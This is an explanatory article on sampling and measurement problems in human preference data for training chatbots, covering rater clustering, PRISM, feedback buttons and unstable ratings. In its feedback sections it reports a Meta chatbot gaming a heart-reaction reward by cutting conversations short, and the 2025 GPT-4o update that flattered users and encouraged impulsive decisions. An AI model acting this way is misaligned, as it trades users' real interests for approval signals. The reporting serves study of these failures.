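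ρ ≈ 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.28 + 3.29) ≈ 0.10

This figure is rough because it combines medians from 18 separate fits and covers only seven people. But it is based on real pairwise choices between language models' outputs, and it matches the value in the running example. It means that if the average rater chose each of two models half the time, a rater one standard deviation away would choose one of them about 65% of the time.

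In the study, GPT-5's stories won 60% of 140 judgments against those of the older GPT-4o. If the judgments had been independent, the 95% interval would have been about 52% to 68%, a clear lead for GPT-5. Accounting for clustering by rater and story pair widened the interval to 43% to 78%, which includes 50%, so the study could not establish a clear lead. The 140 judgments gave as much information as roughly 32 independent ones.

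Scores seem to cluster by rater more than choices do. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters scored the emojis that various language models had produced for a set of sentences. The identity of the rater accounted for 29% of the variance from items, raters and noise. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third with all three raters, but first, fourth or last when the researchers left one out, depending on which one. Part of the 29% probably arises because some people give high scores to everything. That part cancels out when a rater compares two responses, so pairwise preference data should have a lower ρ than scores do.

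The estimate also depends on what counts as a difference between raters. Chew and colleagues analysed a task in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers treated the consensus as the truth, the variance in error between raters was 0.09, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.02. When they measured error against each rater's own later view of the label, the variance was 1.41 and ρ was about 0.3. If 50 raters supplied 2,000 labels each, even the lower ρ would reduce the 100,000 labels to an effective sample of about 2,400, and the higher would reduce them to about 170. Neither value of ρ comes from preference data, and four people are too few to estimate a variance precisely.

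Ignoring ρ can also produce spurious findings about groups. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed a dataset in which 262 people rated how offensive online comments were, giving about 50 labels each. An earlier analysis had reported differences by gender and age. When Maurer and colleagues let each rater have a personal baseline, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect on its own. They think the baselines may explain the change. If a few older raters supply many of the labels, an analysis that treats each label as coming from a different person can mistake those raters' personal habits for the habits of their age group.

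Standard reward model training makes the same simplification. The Bradley–Terry loss adds up comparisons without regard to who made them, and Liu and colleagues point out that the underlying model assumes all raters share one set of preferences. Some researchers correct for heavy contributors when they analyse the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recalculates one result by averaging within each rater first, so that prolific raters don't dominate, and the result changes by less than a point. Weighting raters equally limits any one person's influence, but it can't supply the preferences of people who weren't asked.

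### More raters, more labels per item or more items

A developer who can afford 100,000 labels has to decide how many raters to hire, how many items (here, pairs of replies) to show them, and how many raters should judge each item. Many projects use around three raters per item out of habit. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace the usual three to five labels per item to a 2008 paper on training data, and object that researchers now also use this number for test data.

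Three labels say very little about a single pair. If 60% of users prefer the cautious reply, a majority of three randomly chosen users will prefer the blunt one 35% of the time. With 11 users, the figure is still 25%. Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants to learn. For the average preference across a whole class of prompts, the variance is roughly

Variance ≈ V_rater / R + V_item / N + V_rest / (N × K)

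where R is the number of different raters, N the number of items and K the number of labels per item. The three V terms are the variance between raters, between items and within everything else. Adding labels to each item reduces only the last term. Adding items reduces the last two. Only hiring more people reduces the first.

With 50 raters and the variances from the fiction study, the standard error is 2.2 points whether the 100,000 labels cover 100,000 pairs once or 33,333 pairs three times. With 500 raters, it is 0.7 points in both cases. Papers usually report the number of labels per item, but readers can infer little about sampling error from it unless the papers also report how many people supplied the labels.

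Published advice on labels per item seems contradictory because the studies tried to estimate different things. Pandita, Korn and colleagues used datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and similar subjects to simulate two models, one that answered like the human raters and one that was slightly worse. They varied the number of items (N) and raters per item (K) within a fixed budget and checked how reliably a test could tell the models apart. On every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for at least one measure of performance, almost always with more than 10 raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a plain account of this work, that more items help when the measure is agreement with the majority vote, and more raters help when it concerns the whole range of opinion. An earlier simulation, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance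 Testing?* (2024), found that one measure of the range of opinion required at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends the opposite. Rating every document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. This agrees with the formula, because a ranking depends on averages over many documents. Several labels on one item are worth the money only if someone needs to know how people divide on that item, for example to separate pairs that split users evenly from pairs on which they agree.

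The figure of 1,000 labels is also optimistic, because the simulations behind it drew new raters for every item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues removed that assumption by resampling from real datasets that identify each rater. In one dataset, the same people rated all 20 social media comments in a batch. Distinguishing two models on accuracy took 500 labels when the simulation ignored this grouping and 2,500 when it kept each batch's raters together.

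Small pools do have practical advantages. Each new rater needs screening and training, and experienced raters learn long instructions that newcomers misread. Anthropic's staff were in daily contact with their select workers, who warned them about bugs. The case for a small pool is strongest when raters apply the developer's own policy, since training can reduce the influence of their personal leanings. When raters represent users, a small pool captures too few of those leanings, and capping the number of labels per person would be a sensible compromise.

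How many people a project needs depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple rule for comparing two models:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance of the true preference from 50%, expressed as a proportion, and n is the number of independent judgments needed for a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A true preference of 55% needs about 1,050 independent judgments. Fifty raters with a ρ of 0.1 can supply the equivalent of at most 500, so the developer would need at least 106 raters, however many labels each gave.

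Small differences are common enough for this to matter. Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two models. Each pair had at least 200 clear judgments, and six pairs were within 10 points of an even split. Lee also tested for clustering among judgments of the same prompt and found almost none, but Arena's visitors rarely repeat a prompt. The test did not measure whether a few visitors cast many of the votes.

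### PRISM and the effect of choosing a different sample

PRISM's labels come from unusually many people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in November and December 2023. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, an average of just over five each. Even with a ρ of 0.1, these would be equivalent to about 5,600 independent conversations.

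The participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model. The researchers then asked each of them to have six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them personally and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models replied to the opening message. The researchers asked the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not decide the ratings. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which offered two replies at each turn. The participants scored 68,371 replies in total.

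Kirk and colleagues used samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender in the United Kingdom and the United States, with a target of at least 300 people in each country. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas that kept the most active workforces from dominating. All of these samples are opt-in. The matched samples still differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the dataset as a whole leans towards White, Western and educated people.

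The model rankings depended on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. The rankings also depended on the subject, since Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones. Some of this is sampling error. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, collective preference was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so a team that drew only one such sample could easily have ranked a different model first.

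In the last of the paper's three case studies, Kirk and colleagues measured how much worse off such accidents leave users. They drew a group from the matched American sample, picked the model that the group rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model would suit various populations. They repeated this many times with random groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with groups of 100 drawn only from men, from White participants or from people aged 45 and over.

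Sampling error made smaller groups more likely to choose a model that suited the population less well. Restricting groups to men or to White participants simulates coverage error. Groups of 100 men chose worse models for the American sample as a whole than mixed groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 White participants appeared to choose at least as well for the whole sample as mixed groups did, but their choices left non-White people worse off, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed.

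No choice of sample could have satisfied everyone. The most popular model in the American sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the replies on screen, well above the 25% expected by chance with four replies. Most people still preferred another model. The models date from 2023, so their rankings don't apply to today's assistants, but the disagreement between people is more likely to have lasted. Other researchers have since re-analysed PRISM for inconsistent ratings and used it to train models with weights based on sortition, the selection of citizens by lot.

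### Sampling prompts and pairs

Prompts and pairs of replies are samples too. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so the topics depended partly on who took part. Older participants asked more about elections and travel, and Americans brought up abortion more often than people from any other region. The instructions also strongly influenced the topics. Unguided conversations tended towards recipes and popular culture, but when asked to discuss something controversial, participants raised abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. By design, PRISM therefore contains far more controversy than ordinary use of an assistant would.

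People's preferences appear weaker when the replies they compare are more alike. In PRISM, the opening replies came from different models, while the later ones came from a single model answering twice. The later replies were more alike, and participants' scores for them were closer together. A developer who samples both replies from the model being trained will collect many similar pairs and will need more labels to detect a difference.

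Random selection from a log of real requests gives each request a known chance of entering the dataset, so the sample average estimates the average over the log. Machine learning teams often prefer active learning, which uses the model's predictions to help choose what people label next. The slides by Eckman and colleagues describe two common ingredients: uncertainty sampling, which picks the items with the least certain predictions, and diversity sampling, which spreads the labels across different kinds of items. The team labels a batch, retrains the model and repeats until accuracy levels off or the money runs out, whereas a survey researcher fixes the sample size in advance.

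These habits correspond to two meanings of "representative". In survey research, a representative sample matches the proportions of the population, while in machine learning it gives common and rare cases equal space. The difference is smaller in practice, because survey researchers also oversample small groups they want to study separately, then weight them back down before estimating anything about the whole population.

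The same correction works for prompts. Suppose 70% of users' questions about minor symptoms are routine, and 45% of users prefer the cautious reply to these. The other 30% of questions mention something alarming, and 61.7% of users prefer the cautious reply to those. The overall preference for caution is then 50%. If active learning selects equal numbers of both kinds, the unweighted share will be 53.3%. Weighting each routine label by 0.7/0.5 and each alarming one by 0.3/0.5 restores the 50%, but the developer can calculate these weights only if it recorded how likely each prompt was to be selected.

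A reward model that can tell routine questions from alarming ones may not need this correction, because it can learn a separate preference for each. The equal split would even help it learn the preference for the rarer kind. The correction matters when the model can't tell them apart and learns a single blended preference, or when someone takes the raw 53.3% to describe users.

Uncertainty sampling is also harder with preference data than with photographs of bicycles. A model may be unsure about a pair because it has seen too few similar ones or because people disagree about which reply is better. More labels resolve only the first kind of uncertainty. A selection rule that can't distinguish the two will keep sending raters evenly split pairs, including many that set a cautious reply against a blunt one, long after the data have shown that users disagree.

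Careful allocation also does not make up for having too few labels. Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread thinly over many kinds of prompts, no plan does much better in the worst case than dividing the labels in proportion to how common each kind is. Concentrating the labels helps only when a few kinds of prompts account for most of the difference. Curated test questions can make differences easier to detect. Across pairs of models that appeared in both Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of questions, preferences typically varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in Arena. But a result from the fixed set may not hold for other questions that users ask.

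## Nonresponse and self-selection among raters and users

Even a perfect random sample helps only if the people in it answer. Unit nonresponse occurs when someone in the sample does not take part, and item nonresponse occurs when someone takes part but leaves a question blank.

Preference data has both unit and item nonresponse. Unit nonresponse occurs when a platform member sees a rating task and ignores it, or when a user reads a chatbot's reply and doesn't click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Item nonresponse occurs when a rater skips a hard pair. A rater who quits after three pairs falls between the two, and survey researchers call this a break-off. A tie is a real answer ("these two are equally good"), but many rating screens don't offer it as an option.

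### How many raters drop out

In its simplest form, a response rate is the number of completed interviews divided by the number of eligible people in the sample. Developers can seldom calculate one for crowdwork, because they don't know how many workers saw the task and skipped it. They can count the workers who start and then quit, and there are often many. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports on 2,742 crowdworkers who began a task judging statements for research on misinformation. Three-quarters quit, most after the first statement, another 14% failed a quality check, and 11% finished. In a similar study of statements about COVID-19, *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), 50% quit and 31% finished.

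People who stay longer supply more of the labels. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) reports that fewer than 10% of the 1,134 crowdworkers it studied were still working by the 50th task. Average accuracy held steady throughout, which is reassuring if the labels have right answers, but a developer can't infer from this whether the people who stayed like the same replies as those who left.

The bias from nonresponse depends on whether people's reasons for taking part are related to their answers, so a low response rate does not prove that results are biased. The Pew Research Center once asked the same questions in a quick survey with a 25% response rate and a more persistent one with a 50% rate. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons.

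### From participation to bias

Eckman and colleagues give the example of a survey on health insurance that researchers hand out in doctors' waiting rooms. Insured people are more likely to be sitting there, so the survey overestimates how many people have insurance. In general, let p be each person's probability of taking part and y that person's answer, with 1 for the cautious reply and 0 for the blunt one. Then, for a large frame,

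Nonresponse bias = Cov(p, y) / mean of p

The covariance is positive if people who prefer caution are more likely to take part, negative if they are less likely, and zero if taking part is unrelated to preference.

In the running example, 45% of the platform's members prefer the cautious reply. Suppose that 8% of them accept the task, compared with 12% of those who prefer the blunt reply, perhaps because people who worry about symptoms would rather not read about them. Out of every 1,000 members, 36 who prefer caution and 66 who prefer bluntness take part, so the estimate is 36/102, or about 35%. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance of −0.0099 divided by the mean participation probability of 0.102 gives a bias of −9.7 percentage points.

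Together with the coverage error, this puts the estimate almost 15 points below the true share of 50%. After training with a τ of 0.1, the assistant would give the cautious reply about one time in 430.

The bias depends only on the ratio between the two groups' participation rates. Rates of 16% and 24% produce the same bias as rates of 0.4% and 0.6%. Higher pay that doubles both rates therefore yields twice as many labels but leaves the bias unchanged. To reduce the bias, it has to raise the reluctant group's rate by a larger factor than the eager group's.

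The same formula accounts for break-offs if p is replaced by the number of labels each person supplies. If the raters who prefer caution stop after 20 pairs on average and the others after 30, the share of labels that favour caution falls from 35% to 27%.

### Why more data does not remove the bias

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the error of any sample average as a product of three terms:

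Error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that ended up in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. The term ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the population between taking part (1 or 0) and the answer. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however people came to be in the dataset, but it does not account for errors in the recorded answers.

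Random selection keeps ρ extremely small, typically around 1/√N for a population of N people, so it shrinks as the population grows. When people select themselves, nothing makes it shrink. Even a tiny ρ then does a great deal of harm in a large population, which is easiest to see from the effective sample size:

Effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large election survey, the correlation between reporting a voting intention and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005, which most researchers would dismiss. If 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, answered a survey with that correlation, the effective sample size would be (0.01 / 0.99) × 40,000, or about 400. A random sample of 400 voters would be just as accurate.

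The running example is much worse. Its ρ of −0.066 and f of 0.102 give an effective sample size of 26. If the platform has 100,000 members, 10,200 take part, and the usual 95% margin of error around the 35% estimate is ±0.9 points. If it has a million members, 102,000 take part and the margin narrows to ±0.3 points. The estimate is wrong by the same amount in both cases, so the larger sample only adds false confidence.

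Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, and Meng needed the actual election result to calculate it. Effective sample size is inversely proportional to the square of ρ, so reducing ρ by a fifth raises effective sample size by more than half. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore usually learn more by persuading a few hundred reluctant people to take part than by accepting another ten thousand volunteers.

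### Why taking part and preferring might go together

Hardly anyone accepts or declines a rating task because of how they feel about blunt replies. Participation and labels would have to be connected through people's traits, as with the annoyed cyclist in the example from Eckman and colleagues. Their argument requires traits to affect both participation and labels. The traits that affect participation can differ from those that affect labels, as long as the two are correlated.

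There is fairly good evidence that raters' traits affect their labels. Studies that Eckman and colleagues cite found that raters' age and education affected whether they saw comments on Wikipedia as personal attacks, and that conservative raters were less likely to flag anti-Black language. Traits may even affect what people see, since raters in the United States were more likely than raters in India to find a bird in an ambiguous image. These tasks are quite different from choosing between two chatbot replies. The regional differences in PRISM's model rankings are more relevant to that choice, but the reanalysis by Maurer and colleagues is a reason for caution about demographic effects. The traits that matter may well be ones nobody records, such as patience or trust in doctors.

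Researchers have barely tested how people's traits affect whether they take part in preference data collection. As evidence, Eckman and colleagues point to differences between platform members and the public. Members of Mechanical Turk, for instance, are younger and poorer than other Americans and less likely to live in the South. That comparison shows who joins a platform, but not which members accept a task of comparing chatbot replies, which would require records of the people who declined.

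*A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers* (2024) compared dropouts with the rest of its 77 participants on gender and on whether they preferred to do one thing at a time or several at once. It found no statistically significant difference in either, and took this as evidence against survivorship bias. But 77 people are far too few to rule that bias out. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 8% and 12% would require nearly 900 people in each group.

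A developer could try to weaken either link. Survey organisations encourage participation with appeals to public service, small gifts and repeated reminders. Eckman and colleagues doubt that this would work as well for labeling, since many people have no interest in it. Training raters to label alike would weaken the other link, but it would also suppress the preferences the developer wants to measure. Weighting, which a later section covers, adjusts how much each group counts without changing the raters' preferences.

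### Feedback buttons

In March 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that the bias of the human feedback raters made him more nervous than any other. Eckman, Kern and colleagues put the remark at the front of their slides for *The Science of Data Collection*. Many products also collect feedback from their own users. This eliminates coverage error for current users, because every user is in the frame, but it introduces nonresponse on a scale that no pollster would accept.

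In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined the logs of 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and in about 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to people having little reason to interrupt their work. The sample excluded anyone with ten requests or fewer, so these were fairly committed users.

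More users react in words, though they are still a minority. *WildFeedback* (2024) searched 148,715 multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, for remarks such as "thank you" or "revise it". About 12.8% contained such feedback, and conversations with a complaint outnumbered those with a sign of satisfaction by about 2.5 to 1. Complaints are more common partly because dissatisfied users have to say something to get a better answer, while satisfied users can just leave.

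Little is known about which users give feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak. Among the 78 people who had given no feedback through the interface, the most common reason, given by 35%, was not knowing they could.

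Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey also has a selection problem. They recruited partly through AI forums and screened some participants on whether they had given feedback, and they say the sample does not represent any wider group. Of those who used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. That is very hard to reconcile with the 0.6% of turns in Google's logs, even allowing for the different products and units.

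Developers must also decide what a missing rating means before they can train on unrated replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta with the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of its chatbot can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies receive one. The team trained a reward model to predict the heart, coding replies with a heart as 1 and all others as 0. In survey terms, this counts every nonresponse as a "no".

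Hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave one to say goodbye. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. When Han and colleagues gave the new reward model a large weight in training, the rate of hearts rose by 28%, while the score from a separate helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes tried to end conversations before the user had finished. Hearts rose from roughly 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies, so users' views of more than 99.8% of replies remained unknown.

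Hearts carried some information, since new users who gave more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. The reward model also predicted which versions of the chatbot would attract more hearts, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions. But that correlation only compares predicted hearts with actual hearts, and both could misrepresent users as a whole, just as two polls of the same volunteers can agree and still be wrong about the public.

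### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

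OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. It said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. OpenAI did not say how much of the shift the thumbs data accounted for.

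OpenAI's checks missed the problem, and no test before release measured sycophancy specifically. Offline tests looked good, and so did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

There is little evidence that this happened through self-selection, with a small and unusual group of raters teaching the model to flatter everyone. OpenAI published neither the share of users who rated replies nor any comparison between them and the users who didn't. Its own explanation is that people liked replies in the moment that did not serve them well later. That is a measurement error, and it would remain even if all 500 million users rated every reply. The A/B tests also suggest a cause other than self-selection, since OpenAI says that such tests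 also track usage patterns, which include people who never rate a reply. However, OpenAI did not report those results separately.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI classifiers to find conversations with Anthropic's Claude that had "disempowerment potential", meaning that the assistant might lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Among rated conversations, these had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had already acted on the advice in ways that conflicted with their values, often with signs of regret. It was above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they had not noticed the harm and so could not reflect it in their ratings.

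When the researchers tested a standard preference model, built to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, it neither strongly rewarded nor strongly penalised disempowering ones, so this approval did not carry directly into training.

Selection can make trends in ratings hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* found that rates of disempowerment potential in rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and lists a change in who gives feedback among the possible reasons. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people have cause to click thumbs-down on a failed task, so emotional conversations make up more of the rated ones. The ratings could shift in this way even if nobody's preferences or conversations had changed.

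Short-term approval and self-selection need different remedies. Asking users again a week later would help with short-term approval but might increase nonresponse. Asking a random selection of users to rate a reply would help with self-selection but not with short-term approval. The developer would at least know whom it had asked and could compare those who answered with those who did not, which crowdwork platforms usually don't allow. OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which addresses short-term approval. It also planned an "alpha" phase for users interested in giving feedback before a launch, but those testers would also be self-selected.

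### Skips, ties and "don't know"

Item nonresponse depends heavily on whether the interface allows it. Many labeling tasks force a choice, so the dataset has no blanks and looks complete. Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. Some fear that it gives people an easy way to avoid thinking, while others argue that people can legitimately have no opinion and that a forced answer from them is worse than none. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites sixty years of research in which people answered questions on which they held no real opinion.

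The most direct evidence from labeling is a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues, which Eckman and colleagues summarise. Half of the raters had a "don't know" option and half did not. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels was the same with or without it. This largely answers the worry that raters would use the option to escape work, at least for that task. It is weaker evidence that the rest held a view. Paid raters may suspect that "don't know" will count against them, and they can always guess instead. Raters can also invent a preference between two similar replies more easily than a fact about an image.

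Even a rarely used option can be informative. In another study that Eckman and colleagues describe, raters who marked relations between entities in text could flag a label as uncertain. They used the flag more often in some genres than in others, and the model trained on the labels performed poorly in the same genres. Without the flag, a developer would have seen only the model's poor performance.

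Suppose 100 raters compare two replies: 30 prefer the cautious one, 20 prefer the blunt one, and 50 have no preference. If raters must choose and the undecided split evenly, the dataset shows 55% for the cautious reply. If raters can record a tie, it shows 60% for the cautious reply among those who chose, and also that half the raters were indifferent. A developer who later discards the ties loses that second piece of information. If raters must choose and most of the undecided pick the longer reply or the one on the left, either reply can come out ahead.

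A rater who answers "about the same" is judging the replies, while one who answers "I can't judge" may lack the knowledge to compare them or may have found them too long to read for the pay. If raters skip long pairs, short pairs and patient raters will be overrepresented in the remaining labels. ChatGPT's 2023 interface let users who regenerated a reply rate the new one as better, worse or the same, as Cooper and Zafiroglu record. Only people who had requested a second reply saw this question, and many of them were presumably unhappy with the first.

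## Whether raters hold the preferences they report

People answer poll questions even when they have no opinion, and a rater paid to click one of two buttons has an extra reason to do so. The running example has so far assumed that every rater has a preference between the cautious and the blunt reply and records it faithfully. When this assumption fails, the result is measurement error, which can arise even in a perfect sample.

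### Four answers that look alike

Suppose four raters all choose a cautious reply about symptoms over a blunt one. A retired nurse has long believed that people should get their symptoms checked, and she would make the same choice next month. A student has never thought about the issue. He notices that the cautious reply lists three possible causes and decides that thoroughness matters most, but he would have picked the blunt reply if he had noticed its friendly opening first. A driver has no preference and chooses only because the task requires an answer. A translator would rather get blunt advice herself, but she picks the cautious reply because she takes "better" to mean "more informative".

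The dataset holds four identical records. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that developers should handle such answers differently from one another. Under their approach, developers would train on the nurse's choice, treat the student's with caution while improving the task, drop the driver's or give it less weight, and clarify the question the translator answered.

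When a rater clicks on one response without actually preferring it, the click records what survey researchers call a non-attitude. The idea goes back to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the correlation between their answers was so low that many people seemed to be answering at random. Later researchers found that such answers don't predict what people do or fit with their views on related questions. Even well-informed people give them when a question is new to them, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. But a low correlation does not prove that people lack opinions, because a vague question can also lead people with firm views to change their answers.

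The student's preference is what psychologists call a constructed preference, one that a person forms while answering. In a 1971 experiment, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher value on the gamble they had rejected. Preference data include both choices and scores, so the same raters could rank the same replies one way when choosing and the opposite way when scoring. Constructed preferences still carry some information. Someone who would choose reply A 75% of the time, depending on what stood out, has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable.

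| Kind of answer | Same question later | Same question in other words | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference | Same answer | Same answer | It passes both tests and fits the rater's related answers |
| Constructed preference | Often changes | Often changes | Vary the wording or order and see whether the answer follows |
| Non-attitude | Changes at random | Changes at random | Repeat the question after a delay |
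| Stable preference about a different reading | Same answer | Same answer, unless the new words settle the meaning | Ask raters what they took the question to mean |

Repeating the question cannot fully distinguish the student from the driver, because both may change their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them by checking whether the replies gave the rater anything to have a preference about. The translator's answer is the hardest to detect because it passes every consistency test.

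Raters who interpret a question differently can appear to disagree when they hold the same preferences. Suppose raters are asked which of two replies is better, and all agree that the cautious one is more informative and the blunt one kinder. If 70% read "better" as "more informative" and 30% as "kinder", the data will show a 70–30 split, and a retest will reproduce it. Interviews can reveal the two readings. Survey researchers also test for differential item functioning by comparing people from different groups who answer most questions alike and checking whether the groups still differ on a particular question. Without these checks, a developer may build two personalised assistants for people who want the same thing.

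### Accidental repeats in PRISM

These tests need raters who judged the same thing more than once, and few preference datasets include such raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found accidental repeats in PRISM and looked for near-repeats in the harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 100 American members of Prolific rated how harmful it would be for an assistant to answer each of 150 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

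Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated in each of two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences they found within raters. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

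The paper also reports that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the 19.9% figure. A check in the appendix suggests an explanation. It counts 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. PRISM participants scored up to four replies to each opening prompt, so most of these pairs are probably different replies to one prompt. Participants were supposed to score good and poor replies differently, so giving one reply 80 and another 40 doesn't show that their preferences were inconsistent.

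The smaller set has a milder version of the same problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 70 dropped out when Ghafouri and colleagues required the replies to be identical. After they also required the same prompt and the same model, 44 remained, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. They sorted these cases by hand:

| Class | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
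| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact (confusion or inattention) | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a user's political statement got 63 and 85 |

No obvious preference would lead someone to score the same greeting both 10 and 100. But the table is a poor estimate of how common non-attitudes are, because it includes only inconsistent cases. The paper doesn't give the number of identical repeats that received similar scores, so the 57% of cases classed as non-attitudes can't be converted into a share of all ratings.

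The sorting also relied on judgment. The researchers coded each case on five features, including whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content. They decided that nobody could hold one about a greeting or a thank-you, and they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues see the close link between content and class as support for their categories, but they had used content to help assign the class. They also argue that these failures are common in judgments about values, yet only four of the 44 cases concerned values.

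PRISM's design may also explain some of the gaps, because participants scored each reply beside others that could change from one occasion to the next. A greeting might deserve 50 next to a warmer one and 100 next to an error message. In one supposed non-attitude, a participant gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply to a user's thanks for investment advice, but may have been scoring the advice. Kirk and colleagues warn that a slider demands more thought than a simple choice and adds some noise within each person. Participants also never saw their scores as numbers, so they could not deliberately repeat one.

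A planned retest avoids most of these problems. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The "slightly better" group had only 29 comparisons, so its true rate could easily be 50% or 70%. The researchers nevertheless decided to train and test their reward model only on the strong preferences. They had chosen pairs whose replies differed substantially, so preferences may be less stable for ordinary pairs.

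Ratings that describe responses may be more consistent than preferences between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Repeating an exact score is harder than choosing the same response twice, so these raters were probably more consistent than the ten people in the preference retest. However, both samples are small, and the tasks differ in other ways.

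### Harm ratings and the missing retest

Each of the 100 people in PluriHarms rated all 150 prompts once, in a single session, so the figure of 35.7% comes from comparing different prompts. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from benign to plainly harmful, and kept at most two versions of any request. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of prompts similar enough to use. They judged the two prompts to be equivalent in three pairs and to differ in how harmful they were in the other four.

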